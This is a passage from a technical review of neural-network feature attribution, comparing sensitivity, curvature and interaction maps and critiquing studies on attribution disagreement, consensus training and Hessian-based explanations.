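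On photographs, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME with KernelSHAP, two methods that hide random sets of image regions and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs. Their rank correlation was 0.90. At the level of single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. They suggest that disagreement may depend on the granularity of the features. This is plausible, but the two correlations can't establish it because the methods changed too. LIME and KernelSHAP work similarly, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad come from the two groups that disagreed on COMPAS.

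A second group of 25 people then judged pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the methods disagree. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition.

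The study's best-known figure is that 86% of participants who had encountered such disagreements at work (12 of 14) either relied on personal rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve the disagreements. This is good evidence that practitioners had no agreed procedure in 2022, but a sample of 14 is too small to support a precise percentage.

### Defect or different questions

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful. They trained text classifiers with an extra penalty that keeps the internal representations of different words distinct. On a question-classification task, one such penalty raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.52 to 0.98 in a recurrent network. On film reviews, the same penalty lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.64.

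Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train for consensus directly. Their loss rewards agreement between the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients:

loss = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

The weight λ sets the importance of consensus, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The printed formula mistakenly has a plus sign in front of λ, which would reward disagreement.) The formula includes both correlations because either can miss something. The Spearman term ranks absolute scores, so two maps with opposite signs can have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

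With λ = 0.5 on California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods in the loss rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. On a dataset of electricity prices, consensus training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

A network trained to make its explanations agree could in principle do so by making them all equally meaningless. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. Random scores would have put one there more than 98% of the time, so the explanations had not become meaningless.

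Consensus training also made the networks more linear, but linearity doesn't explain the increase in agreement. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in consensus. This makes sense because sensitivity and contribution can differ even in a linear model, as they did for the two investments. Consensus training must have some other effect, perhaps making a few features so dominant that every method ranks them first.

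The investments also show that a decision can have more than one importance ranking. Koenen and Wright give further evidence that a method can suit one question but not another. In one simulation, only half of 20 features affected the outcome. When the effects were linear, the raw gradient separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. In another simulation, the correlations between its scores for continuous features and those features' actual contributions to individual predictions were scattered around zero. The simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, so real models may have further sources of disagreement.

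Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey takes this argument furthest. According to the survey, the usual comparison, such as a plain gradient map against KernelSHAP, is between different quantities, so agreement would be strange. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more broadly. It fixes the behaviour being explained and the type of score, then counts as disagreement any difference that comes from how methods hide features or handle interactions.

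The survey's rule that only methods with shared settings can disagree informatively is too strict, although the survey is right about many reported disagreements. Two methods that share every setting are usually the same method, so hardly any disagreement would count as informative. A difference between methods can also be informative when we know what each one computes. For example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same result on linear models, so a difference between them shows that the model is nonlinear. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a visual tool for comparing explanations, also treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

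Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when the methods share settings. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports correlations above 0.91 on three datasets between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another method that measures contributions relative to a baseline. Both used the same network and the same rule for choosing the baseline, so the paper treats the high values as a sign of consistent configuration, not as an independent check of correctness. LIME and SHAP, applied to one fixed network, had a rank correlation of −0.137.

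Consensus training may suit someone who is still choosing a model and wants its explanations to depend less on the attribution method. It can't explain an existing network, because the new maps describe a different network. It could also remove the differences that someone comparing sensitivity with curvature wants to study.

### How processing creates agreement

Strips A and B have a pixel correlation of −0.18, yet each adds up to 20 over its left half and 3 over its right half. Adding neighbouring pixels in pairs is enough to turn both into (10, 10, 1, 2), with a correlation of 1. The pooled maps support the claim that the left half matters more, but not any claim about which pixel within a pair matters. The same limit applies to the blockwise interaction map in FFCA's bird experiment.

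Pooling also makes chance agreement more likely. The correlation between two unrelated maps with 50,176 independent pixels typically differs from zero by about 0.004. For two unrelated grids of 7 by 7 blocks, the typical difference is about 0.14, and roughly one pair in twenty will have a correlation above 0.28 or below -0.28. The reference maps should therefore go through the same pooling as the maps being compared.

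Blurring has a similar effect but keeps the number of pixels unchanged. Replacing each value in A and B with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours raises the correlation from −0.18 to 0.75.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested the effect of blurring attribution maps on grids of four photographs. They scored each map's localisation as the share of its positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. One method they tested was Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a weighted sum of the network's last convolutional feature maps. On the VGG11 network, blurring the Integrated Gradients maps raised the rank correlation between their localisation scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.34 to 0.80. An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*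 (2023), reports a rise from 0.3 to 0.78 on the larger VGG19.

Each map contributed a single number to these figures, so they show that the two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. They are not correlations between the maps themselves. Part of the increase is probably genuine, because blurring averages out noise in the gradients, and the blurred maps also located the correct photograph much better. But the result doesn't measure agreement in fine detail, and some scores spread into neighbouring photographs.

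Colour scales can make different maps look alike. If each panel has its own scale, the highest score is equally bright in every panel, however small it is. Capping the brightest values can also hide differences. With a cap of 2, the third and fourth pixels of A and B look identical, although their scores are (8, 2) in one strip and (2, 8) in the other.

Sensitivity and curvature have different units, but both can be plotted on a common scale as the change in output that each Taylor term predicts for a chosen step size δ. This change is |gᵢ|δ for sensitivity and ½|Hᵢᵢ|δ² for curvature. With δ = 0.1, a slope of 4 gives a predicted change of 0.4, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.02. The common scale shows that the first change is 20 times as large as the second, whereas separate scales would make both equally bright.

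How closely two maps agree also depends on the layer to which each method is applied. People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the pixels, so the two explain different portions of the network. Rao and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the correct photograph poorly when applied to the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer. Much of the apparent difference between the methods therefore came from the choice of layer.

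However, applying every method at the last layer can force them to agree. ResNet-18 averages its final feature maps over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, so each logit is a linear function of those feature maps. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline therefore give identical maps there, whatever the network has learned. The maps are also coarse. For an image of 448 by 448 pixels, the last layer has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, which software stretches to the size of the image. The map's 200,704 pixels therefore come from only 196 values.

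For the same reason, the logit's curvatures and interactions with respect to the final feature maps are all zero, even after smoothing the earlier layers. Comparing sensitivity with curvature therefore requires computing both maps with respect to either the same earlier layer or the pixels.

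## Why the three maps often coincide on convolutional networks

Najafi and colleagues write that the Impact, Non-linearity and Interaction maps in their bird experiment look alike, which they describe as "expected in CNNs" (convolutional neural networks). They give three reasons: regions that strongly influence the output usually also have curvature once Softplus has replaced ReLU, the blockwise interaction estimate shows only large structures, and each panel has its own colour scale.

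Processing choices, such as blocks and colour scales, can make quite different maps look alike, as they did with strips A and B. The claim that influence and curvature go together is about the network itself, and Najafi and colleagues give no measurement to support it. They judged the similarity by eye, on one simple network, and did not report a correlation coefficient for the maps. Readers can't easily check the similarity for themselves, because the figure's caption mentions only Impact maps and still contains a drafting note about replacing placeholder images.

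There are mathematical reasons to expect some agreement, but they are weaker than the remark suggests, and the strongest one does not apply to this experiment.

### Shared weights

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of smooth units. Unit k takes the weighted sum zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ + bₖ, applies an activation function s such as Softplus, and passes the result to the output with weight aₖ. Differentiating the output once and then twice gives

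gᵢ = Σₖ aₖ s′(zₖ) wₖᵢ

Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ aₖ s″(zₖ) wₖᵢ wₖⱼ

Both formulas contain the same weights. If all of a pixel's weights are zero, its slope, curvature and interactions are zero too. Tripling a pixel's weights while keeping every zₖ fixed triples its slope and its interactions, and multiplies its curvature by nine. Pixels with large weights therefore tend to be bright in all three maps, and the curvature map has the most contrast.

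Deeper networks have the same structure. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive an exact formula for the input Hessian of a network with smooth units. Let Bₖᵢ be the slope of zₖ with respect to pixel i, and Fₖ the slope of the explained output with respect to unit k's output. Then

gᵢ = Σₖ Fₖ s′(zₖ) Bₖᵢ, adding over the units of any one hidden layer

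Hᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fₖ s″(zₖ) Bₖᵢ Bₖⱼ, adding over the units of all hidden layers

The derivation assumes only that each layer multiplies its input by a matrix before applying s. Convolution is such a multiplication, so the formula also covers convolutional networks. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) use the overlap in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, where their algorithm for bounding the size of the Hessian runs their algorithm for bounding the gradient as a subroutine.

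The maps agree most reliably in their dark parts. When a Softplus unit's weighted sum is far below zero, s′ and s″ are both close to zero, so the unit adds almost nothing to any of the maps. If every unit that depends on a patch of sky is in this state, the patch will be dark in all three. Shared dark patches raise the correlation over the whole image, so a high correlation does not necessarily mean that the maps agree about the bright pixels.

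### Why shared weights do not guarantee agreement

The formulas use the same weights but differ in the factors s′ and s″. In a simple example, two pixels each feed a separate unit with weight 1, and both units have an output weight of 1. One unit has z = 5 and the other has z = 0. The table gives the slopes and curvatures for three values of the Softplus parameter β.

| β | Slope, z = 5 | Slope, z = 0 | Curvature, z = 5 | Curvature, z = 0 |
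|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 2.5 |

The sensitivity map ranks the pixel with z = 5 higher at every β, while the curvature map ranks it lower. The second derivative of Softplus peaks at zero and falls off on both sides, so slope and curvature rise together only in units where z is negative. In active units, which supply most of the gradient, a higher z means more slope and less curvature.

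This matters less with heavier smoothing. Under light smoothing (large β), the few units near their kinks dominate the curvature map, and they may depend on a different part of the photograph from the units that supply the slope. As β approaches zero, every unit in this one-layer network has s′ ≈ 1/2 and s″ ≈ β/4, whatever its z, so differences in z no longer separate the maps, but the maps also stop depending on the photograph. Averaging over noise has a similar effect, because wider noise reaches more kinks. A high correlation under heavy smoothing is therefore weaker evidence than the same correlation under light smoothing.

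Maps can also differ because of signs. Consider two networks with one input x, built from the same two Softplus units with β = 1:

s(x) + s(−x) has slope 0 and curvature 0.5 at x = 0

s(x) − s(−x) has slope 1 and curvature 0 at x = 0

The sum is a rounded V, and the difference is exactly the straight line x. In the sum, the units' slopes cancel and their curvatures add, while the opposite happens in the difference. Both networks have the same input weights, but the input appears only in the curvature map for the sum and only in the sensitivity map for the difference.

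In a real network, each pixel affects many units through weights of both signs. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the maps should still agree. Suppose the weights are random, equally likely to be positive or negative, and three times as large for pixels on the bird as for background pixels. Slopes on the bird are then typically three times as large, and curvatures nine times. In a comparison of one bird pixel with one background pixel, the bird pixel ranks higher about 80% of the time on the sensitivity map and about 93% on the curvature map. The two maps put 75% of such pairs in the same order, but only 50% of pairs from the same region, which is no better than chance.

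In this model, the maps agree only moderately at single pixels but would agree perfectly if each were averaged over regions, and regions are mostly what a person notices when comparing heatmaps by eye. An interaction score already sums absolute values over many partners, so the effects of chance differences in sign largely average out. The score therefore follows the size of the weights more closely than a single slope or curvature does.

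FFCA's scores are also averages of absolute values over a dataset, which removes much of the same randomness. Its maps should therefore agree better than maps of a single photograph, which is a good reason to compute correlations image by image before averaging anything.

Backpropagation multiplies together one matrix per layer, and long products can lose information, so depth might seem to make the maps alike. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that this happens to many methods that replace the gradient with their own backpropagation rule. Several of these rules multiply non-negative matrices, whose product approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. When Sixt and colleagues sent random vectors backwards from late layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the resulting maps became more and more alike.

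The matrices in ordinary backpropagation have entries of both signs, and Sixt and colleagues report that the plain gradient does not converge in this way. Such convergence would make the deep layers contribute the same pattern to all three maps. Without it, depth alone is not enough to explain why the maps coincide.

Training can also reduce a network's curvature without reducing its slope to the same degree. When Singla and Feizi penalized curvature while training small networks on handwritten digits, their upper bound on the networks' curvature fell greatly, with little or no loss of accuracy. A network can evidently become much less curved and still be sensitive enough to classify digits.

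### The softmax loss

When the maps are computed for a loss, the softmax provides a much stronger reason for them to agree. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network. Let W be the matrix whose columns hold the slopes of each class's logit, p the list of class probabilities, and y the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

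1. The slope of the loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ. The chain rule gives the gradient g = W(p − y).
2. Near the image the logits are linear, so W is constant and only p changes. The slope of pₖ with respect to logit l is pₖ(1 − pₖ) if k = l and −pₖpₗ otherwise. As a table, this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Applying the chain rule again gives H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

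Each diagonal entry of H is the curvature of one pixel. It equals the variance of the pixel's slopes across the classes, weighted by the classes' probabilities, so it is never negative.

With two classes, let p now be the probability of the correct class, and d the difference between the slopes of the correct logit and those of the wrong one. Then g = −(1 − p)d and H = p(1 − p)ddᵀ, which means that

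H = κggᵀ, with κ = p/(1 − p)

This is exact at every level of confidence. It makes the curvature of pixel i equal to κgᵢ², and its interaction score equal to κ|gᵢ| times the sum of all the other absolute slopes. With g = (4, 3, 2, 1) and κ = 1, the three maps are:

| Pixel | Sensitivity | Curvature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
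| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 9 = 9 |

All three maps rank the pixels in the same order. This holds in general because pixel i's interaction score minus pixel j's is κ(|gᵢ| − |gⱼ|) times the sum of the other pixels' absolute slopes. The pixel with the steeper slope therefore has the higher interaction score, as long as at least one other pixel has a non-zero slope. If only two pixels have non-zero slopes, their interaction scores tie. A single dominant pixel narrows the relative gaps in the interaction map but can't change the order.

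FFCA's bird classifier distinguishes two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. With only two classes, the three maps of the original ReLU network's loss would rank the pixels of any single photograph identically, even before training. This does not account for the agreement among Najafi and colleagues' maps, because they explained the largest logit instead of the loss. That logit does not depend on the softmax, and its Hessian is zero until Softplus replaces ReLU.

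### Many classes and confident predictions

Singla and colleagues argue that H is close to a multiple of ggᵀ when there are many classes and the network is confident. Their proof assumes that the c − 1 wrong classes each have the same tiny probability ε. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about cε and c − 2 eigenvalues of about ε. W maps the eigenvector of the large eigenvalue onto the direction of the gradient. In Frobenius norm, the part of the matrix with the small eigenvalues is 28% as large as the part with the large one for 10 classes, and 3% as large for 1,000.

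They then conclude that H itself has rank one, which does not follow without a further condition on W. The exact curvature of a pixel under the loss is

Hᵢᵢ = [p/(1 − p)] gᵢ² + (1 − p)Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is the variance of the pixel's slopes across the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest evenly among the others. Pixel A has a slope of 2 for the correct logit and 0 for every other logit. Pixel B has a slope of 0 for the correct logit, 3 for half of the wrong ones and −3 for the other half. Under the loss, A's slope has a size of 0.04 and B's slope is zero. Yet A has a curvature of 0.078 and B has a curvature of 0.18. Adding more classes in the same pattern does not change these numbers.

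The proof does not cover such cases because it compares the two parts of diag(p) − ppᵀ before W multiplies them, and W can magnify the smaller part. Singla and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the error of the rank-one approximation fell quickly as the number of classes and the confidence increased. But they used random values for W, so the slopes of many classes were unlikely to line up as they do for pixel B. With random slopes and many classes, Vᵢ is also nearly the same for every pixel, so it barely affects the ranking.

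In a trained network, Vᵢ can differ from pixel to pixel. It will be small everywhere if one rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability, for example when malamute is the only plausible alternative to husky. This is close to the two-class case, where the maps agree exactly. So for curvature maps of the loss, how the remaining probability is distributed may matter more than whether the network is 95% or 99.9% confident.

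### Testing first-order against second-order maps

Singla and colleagues tested their argument with two attribution methods, Context-Aware First-Order (CAFO) and Context-Aware Second-Order (CASO). Both look for the change Δ to the image that raises the estimated loss most, subject to penalties, and use the absolute values of Δ as the map:

CAFO maximises g·Δ − λ₁ Σᵢ|Δᵢ| − λ₂ Σᵢ Δᵢ²

CASO maximises g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁ Σᵢ|Δᵢ| − λ₂ Σᵢ Δᵢ²

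The λ₁ penalty favours maps with many zeros, and the λ₂ penalty keeps the change small. The experiment used λ₁ = 0 to isolate the effect of the Hessian. It compared the two maps, rescaled to the same length, for 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. The maps were nearly the same when the network's confidence was high and differed clearly when it was low.

This result is often relevant in practice, because trained classifiers are confident about many photographs. With λ₁ = 0, the CAFO map is the gradient g divided by 2λ₂, and the CASO map is (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. CASO is therefore a gradient map with a correction for the Hessian, so comparing it with CAFO does not compare sensitivity with curvature. If H were zero, the CASO and CAFO maps would be identical, but the curvature map would be blank.

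A small Hessian could also explain the effect of confidence. Singla and colleagues set λ₂ to L/2 + 10, where L is the largest eigenvalue of H. CASO therefore magnifies the direction of strongest curvature by a factor of (L + 20)/20 relative to directions with no curvature, which is 1.05 for L = 1 and 11 for L = 200. With two classes, L is p(1 − p) times the squared length of d, so for a fixed d, L falls by a factor of 250 as confidence rises from 50% to 99.9%. At high confidence, the maps may agree because H is parallel to ggᵀ or because H is small relative to the penalty. The plot doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

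The way CASO was computed may also have increased the agreement. For this test, Singla and colleagues ran ten steps of an optimiser that starts at Δ = 0 and takes its first step along the gradient. Stopping after ten steps could leave CASO closer to CAFO than the exact solution would be.

The same test on SE-ResNet-50, which contains sigmoid units, showed a similar trend. Its logits are not piecewise linear, so the Hessian of the loss has an extra term, the sum of each logit's Hessian multiplied by pₖ − yₖ. At high confidence, this term and the softmax term both shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − p. Greater confidence therefore makes the whole Hessian small, which fits the explanation based on the penalty, but doesn't make the extra term negligible relative to the softmax term. The sigmoid units may also add very little curvature to the logits.

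Later evidence comes from Mehrotra and colleagues, who used CAFO and CASO as baselines for H-Sets. They measured faithfulness with the ROAD metric described earlier and sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the attribution.

| Dataset and network | ROAD, CAFO | ROAD, CASO | Sparsity, CAFO | Sparsity, CASO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
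| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The mean ROAD scores are equal to two decimal places in all eight cases. CASO took between 13 and 123 times as long per image, so by this measure the extra computation brought no benefit.

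Eight consecutive matches in ROAD score suggest that the maps ranked the pixels similarly, although two maps can have the same score while highlighting different pixels. Maps with similar rankings can still differ in sparsity, because ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, while the Gini index depends on the size of their attribution scores. For example, the slopes (4, 3, 2, 1) have a Gini index of 0.25, and squaring them raises it to 0.42 without changing their order. The largest gap in the table, 0.64 against 0.49, is also uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.29.

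The two methods did differ on a second faithfulness metric, which removes random subsets of pixels and correlates their average attribution with the change in the logit. On the bird photographs with DenseNet121, CAFO scored 0.14 and CASO scored −0.02. But CAFO's standard deviation was 0.34, so the difference could easily be noise.

Mehrotra and colleagues used only correctly classified photographs, which networks tend to classify with high confidence. Their tables therefore provide little evidence about low-confidence cases, where Singla and colleagues found large differences and conjecture that second-order maps are more faithful.

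### Locality

Convolution adds a reason for agreement that also applies to logits. According to the formula for the Hessian of a deep network, two pixels can interact only if at least one curved unit depends on both of them. In a stack of four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of one pixel, no unit depends on more than a 9 by 9 patch. If the network then only averages the results and takes a weighted sum, pixels more than eight rows or columns apart do not interact. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each pixel can therefore interact with at most 288 of the 50,175 others.

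A pixel's interaction score is then a sum over nearby pixels. Because neighbouring pixels feed into mostly the same units, all three maps tend to be bright or dark over whole patches. Pooling between the layers widens the area over which pixels can interact, and a fully connected hidden layer after the convolutions removes the limit, because its units can depend on the whole image.

For example, Torop and colleagues compared two convolutional networks that predict lung function. Each network takes a spirometry curve, which records the volume of air a patient has breathed out over time, and predicts the volume exhaled in the first second. The networks' kernels, or grids of weights, had different widths. Using SmoothHess, the researchers found interactions mainly between nearby moments in the network with narrow kernels. With wide kernels, the interactions extended much further along the curve.

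The result agrees with the formula, but it comes from heatmaps of a single patient's curve, and two separately trained networks can differ for other reasons. The result also concerns only the range of the interactions, not whether they resemble the sensitivity map.

The same study also shows that local processing does not force the maps to agree. Torop and colleagues examined curves from patients who had coughed during the test, dividing each curve into half-second intervals. In one curve, where coughing had interrupted the breath within the first four seconds, the first interval had fairly low sensitivity but strong interactions with the intervals in which the curve flattened. In another, with no detectable cough in the first four seconds, the first interval had high sensitivity and weaker interactions. These are only two curves, but the network was convolutional and had a single output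 without a softmax.

The edges of an image can make the three maps agree regardless of its content. In a 3 by 3 convolutional layer with a one-pixel border of zeros, an interior pixel belongs to nine of the patches that the layer processes, a pixel on an edge to six and a corner pixel to four. Pixels in fewer patches have fewer paths to the output, which tends to make their slopes, curvatures and interactions smaller, so all three maps may darken towards the corners. This pattern is easier to see in an average over a dataset, because the edges are in the same place in every image and the content varies.

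### Transformers

Image transformers divide a photograph into patches and combine information from them with attention, which computes each patch's weight from the image itself. The reasons the maps agree on convolutional networks should apply to transformers to different degrees.

Slopes and second derivatives share many factors in any differentiable network because of the chain rule. But attention multiplies weights that depend on the image by values that also depend on it, which can create interactions without a curved activation function. The term 4cd has a similar effect in the four-feature example, where c has an interaction but no slope. Sensitivity and interaction may therefore agree less in networks with attention.

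The softmax argument should partly hold for transformers. The softmax term in the Hessian of the loss has the same formula, but a transformer's logits are curved, so their own Hessians add a term that may be substantial. With two classes, the maps no longer have to coincide exactly.

Locality should weaken most, because attention can connect distant patches from the first layer. Pixels within a patch still enter the network through one shared set of weights, which may keep some fine patterns similar across the maps.

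Neither FFCA nor H-Sets provides measurements that could test these predictions. Najafi and colleagues list transformers as future work, as do Mehrotra and colleagues, who consider adapting their method non-trivial. A useful first experiment would compute sensitivity and curvature maps for the same logit and photographs in a convolutional network and a transformer, then correlate the two maps within each network, both pixel by pixel and patch by patch. If locality matters as much as the formula suggests, the sensitivity and interaction maps should differ more in the transformer, even after averaging over patches.

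## What each kind of divergence can mean

Najafi and colleagues thought it natural that the maps of their bird classifier looked alike, but added that a future disagreement could help locate a failure. If the background were bright only on the sensitivity map, the network would probably be using it directly, whereas if it were bright on the interaction map, the network might be combining it with other cues. None of their photographs showed such a disagreement. Most of the evidence for such interpretations comes from tabular data, with a few cases from text and medicine.

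| Pattern for one feature | What the model may be doing | What else could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sensitivity, little curvature or interaction | The feature has a steady, nearly additive effect | Too little smoothing, a probability near one half, or a network too small to learn more |
| Weak sensitivity, strong curvature | The feature is at a turning point or just below a threshold | A tiny kink that the smoothing exaggerates |
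| Weak sensitivity, strong interaction | The feature matters only with a partner | Slopes of opposite sign that cancel in an average, or two inputs with the same information |
| All three weak, but removing the feature changes the output | The output has saturated | A replacement value that is itself evidence |

"Strong" and "weak" are relative to the other features on the same map. FFCA similarly sorts features into eight types using "high", "mid-range" and "low" scores rather than numerical cut-offs.

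Weak sensitivity combined with strong curvature or interaction occurs mostly at individual inputs. A feature with a strongly curved effect has zero slope only at the turning point, and most inputs lie elsewhere, so the feature usually looks sensitive as well after averaging absolute slopes over a dataset.

### Strong sensitivity with little curvature or interaction

A feature with this pattern should have about the same effect per unit whatever its starting value and whatever the values of the other features. Annual income behaves this way in the loan network with the U-shaped age effect. Its Volatility is 0.0027, so the slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 0.3% of their average. If a feature's slope hardly varies across a dataset of independent features, the feature can't have much curvature or strong interactions there.

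A single input is weaker evidence. An S-shaped effect, such as a soft threshold, is steepest at its midpoint, where its curvature is zero, so its slope and curvature there can't distinguish it from a linear effect. The softmax can cause the same problem across a whole map. In a two-class ReLU network, the curvatures and interactions of the probability all contain the factor 1 − 2p, which is zero when p is one half. An image exactly on the decision boundary can therefore have steep slopes but blank second-order maps.

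The network may also have failed to learn what is in the data. Najafi and colleagues planted an interaction between two features in another synthetic loan dataset. A small network explained only 25% of the variance, and its interaction scores stayed low. A larger one explained 99%, and its interaction scores were more than ten times as high, though they were close to zero for the first 60 epochs. The small network's scores may have described the network correctly but been a poor guide to the data.

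### Weak sensitivity with strong curvature

The sign of the curvature is worth keeping because it distinguishes the bottom of a U-shaped effect, where moving the feature either way raises the output, from the top of a hump, where either move lowers it.

Weak sensitivity with strong positive curvature can mean that a feature is near a threshold and is about to start mattering in one direction only. For example, a Softplus unit with β = 10 has a slope of 0.12 and a curvature of 1.05 just below its kink, at z = −0.2. Just above the kink, at z = 0.2, the curvature is the same but the slope is 0.88. Curvature at a single point can't distinguish a threshold from the bottom of a U.

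The age effect is the best-documented example of a planted turning point. SHAP gave age an importance of 4.5 and loan purpose 6.2, and their average slopes were also similar. But the average curvature of age was almost a hundred times that of loan purpose, and only age had a planted U-shape. Age's average sensitivity was not weak, because most applicants are on one arm of the U. The full pattern, including weak sensitivity, would appear only for applicants near the safest age.

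With light smoothing, a trivial bend can look like a turning point. A kink that changes the slope by 0.01 has a curvature of 0.25 at its centre when β = 100, although it barely changes the output. A broad curve such as 2b² has a curvature near 4 at any reasonable β. Computing the map at several values of β helps catch this problem, since a bright spot that appears at only one of them is suspect.

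### Weak sensitivity with strong interaction

The term 4cd has zero slope with respect to feature c when d is zero, but c affects the term's value once d is nonzero. FFCA's name for such a feature is a "Hidden Interactor".

The loan data in which credit history interacts with recent inquiries provide a test. Najafi and colleagues report that when both of these features were present, credit history had a SHAP importance of 7.56, higher than that of loan purpose. In the network trained without the inquiries, its SHAP importance was only 0.44. The permutation importance of credit history, which is the loss of performance after shuffling its values, fell from 0.22 to 0.0007.

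The example fits the name badly, though, because FFCA defines a Hidden Interactor by low Impact, and credit history had nearly the same Impact as loan purpose. Recent inquiries fit better, with an Impact of 1.8. The same problem affects the function that Najafi and colleagues wrote to illustrate the eight types. It gives the hidden feature h a direct effect of only 0.1h, plus an interaction 8hk with a partner k. The slope in h is 0.1 + 8k, which is small when k is near zero. But if k follows a standard normal distribution, the average absolute slope is about 6.4. Hidden interactors therefore shouldn't be expected to have low sensitivity in averaged scores.

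In the experiment that improved a linear model, the target had no simple linear effects. The researchers used the FFCA curvature and interaction scores to choose two new terms, the square of the debt-to-income ratio and the product of loan purpose and recent inquiries. Adding them raised the model's R², the share of the variance it explains, from 0.009 to 0.697.

This is decent evidence that the scores pointed to real effects, but weaker evidence that the scores were needed. The experiment's four features have only four squares and six products, and an analyst could have added all ten without computing a Hessian. The remaining 30% of the variance may include an interaction involving employment stability, which received no term of its own.

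All of these loan experiments used small networks on synthetic tables in which the researchers had planted the effects. The experiments show that the readings can be right when the network has learned a simple formula, but not how often the readings are right for a photograph.

### Two cases from trained models

The spirometry network of Torop and colleagues shows low sensitivity with strong interaction in real medical data. Clinics normally discard a breathing test if the patient coughs. The researchers trained the network on tests rejected for this reason from the UK Biobank, a large health database.

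In the curve with an early cough, the first half-second had the pattern and interacted most strongly with the part the cough flattened. In the curve without one, the strongest interactions were near small fluctuations later in the breath.

Torop and colleagues expected something like this, since coughing is known to distort the measurement and a good model should account for it. That reading is plausible, but it rests on two curves. The curves also record the total volume breathed out so far, so neighbouring values rise together. The derivative at one moment measures the effect of changing that value while holding the rest fixed, which would give a curve no patient could produce. The network's response to such a change may not show much about how it handles a cough.

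Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large body of text, classed it as positive and showed the positive interaction between "not" and "bad" described at the start. A convolutional network trained from scratch classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its main interactions were negative, between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". On the whole validation set, DistilBERT was 91% accurate and the convolutional network 82%. They concluded that DistilBERT had learned how negation works and the convolutional network largely had not.

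Some of these scores could instead come from the softmax. Suppose each word adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, the difference between the two logits, and the explained output is the probability p of a positive review. The interaction of two words is then p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the product of their effects on the log-odds. When p is low, a mildly positive word such as "movie" gets a negative interaction with a negative word such as "bad", even though the model only adds their effects on the log-odds. The convolutional network's scores fit this pattern, as do the interactions in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", including the positive ones among the adjectives.

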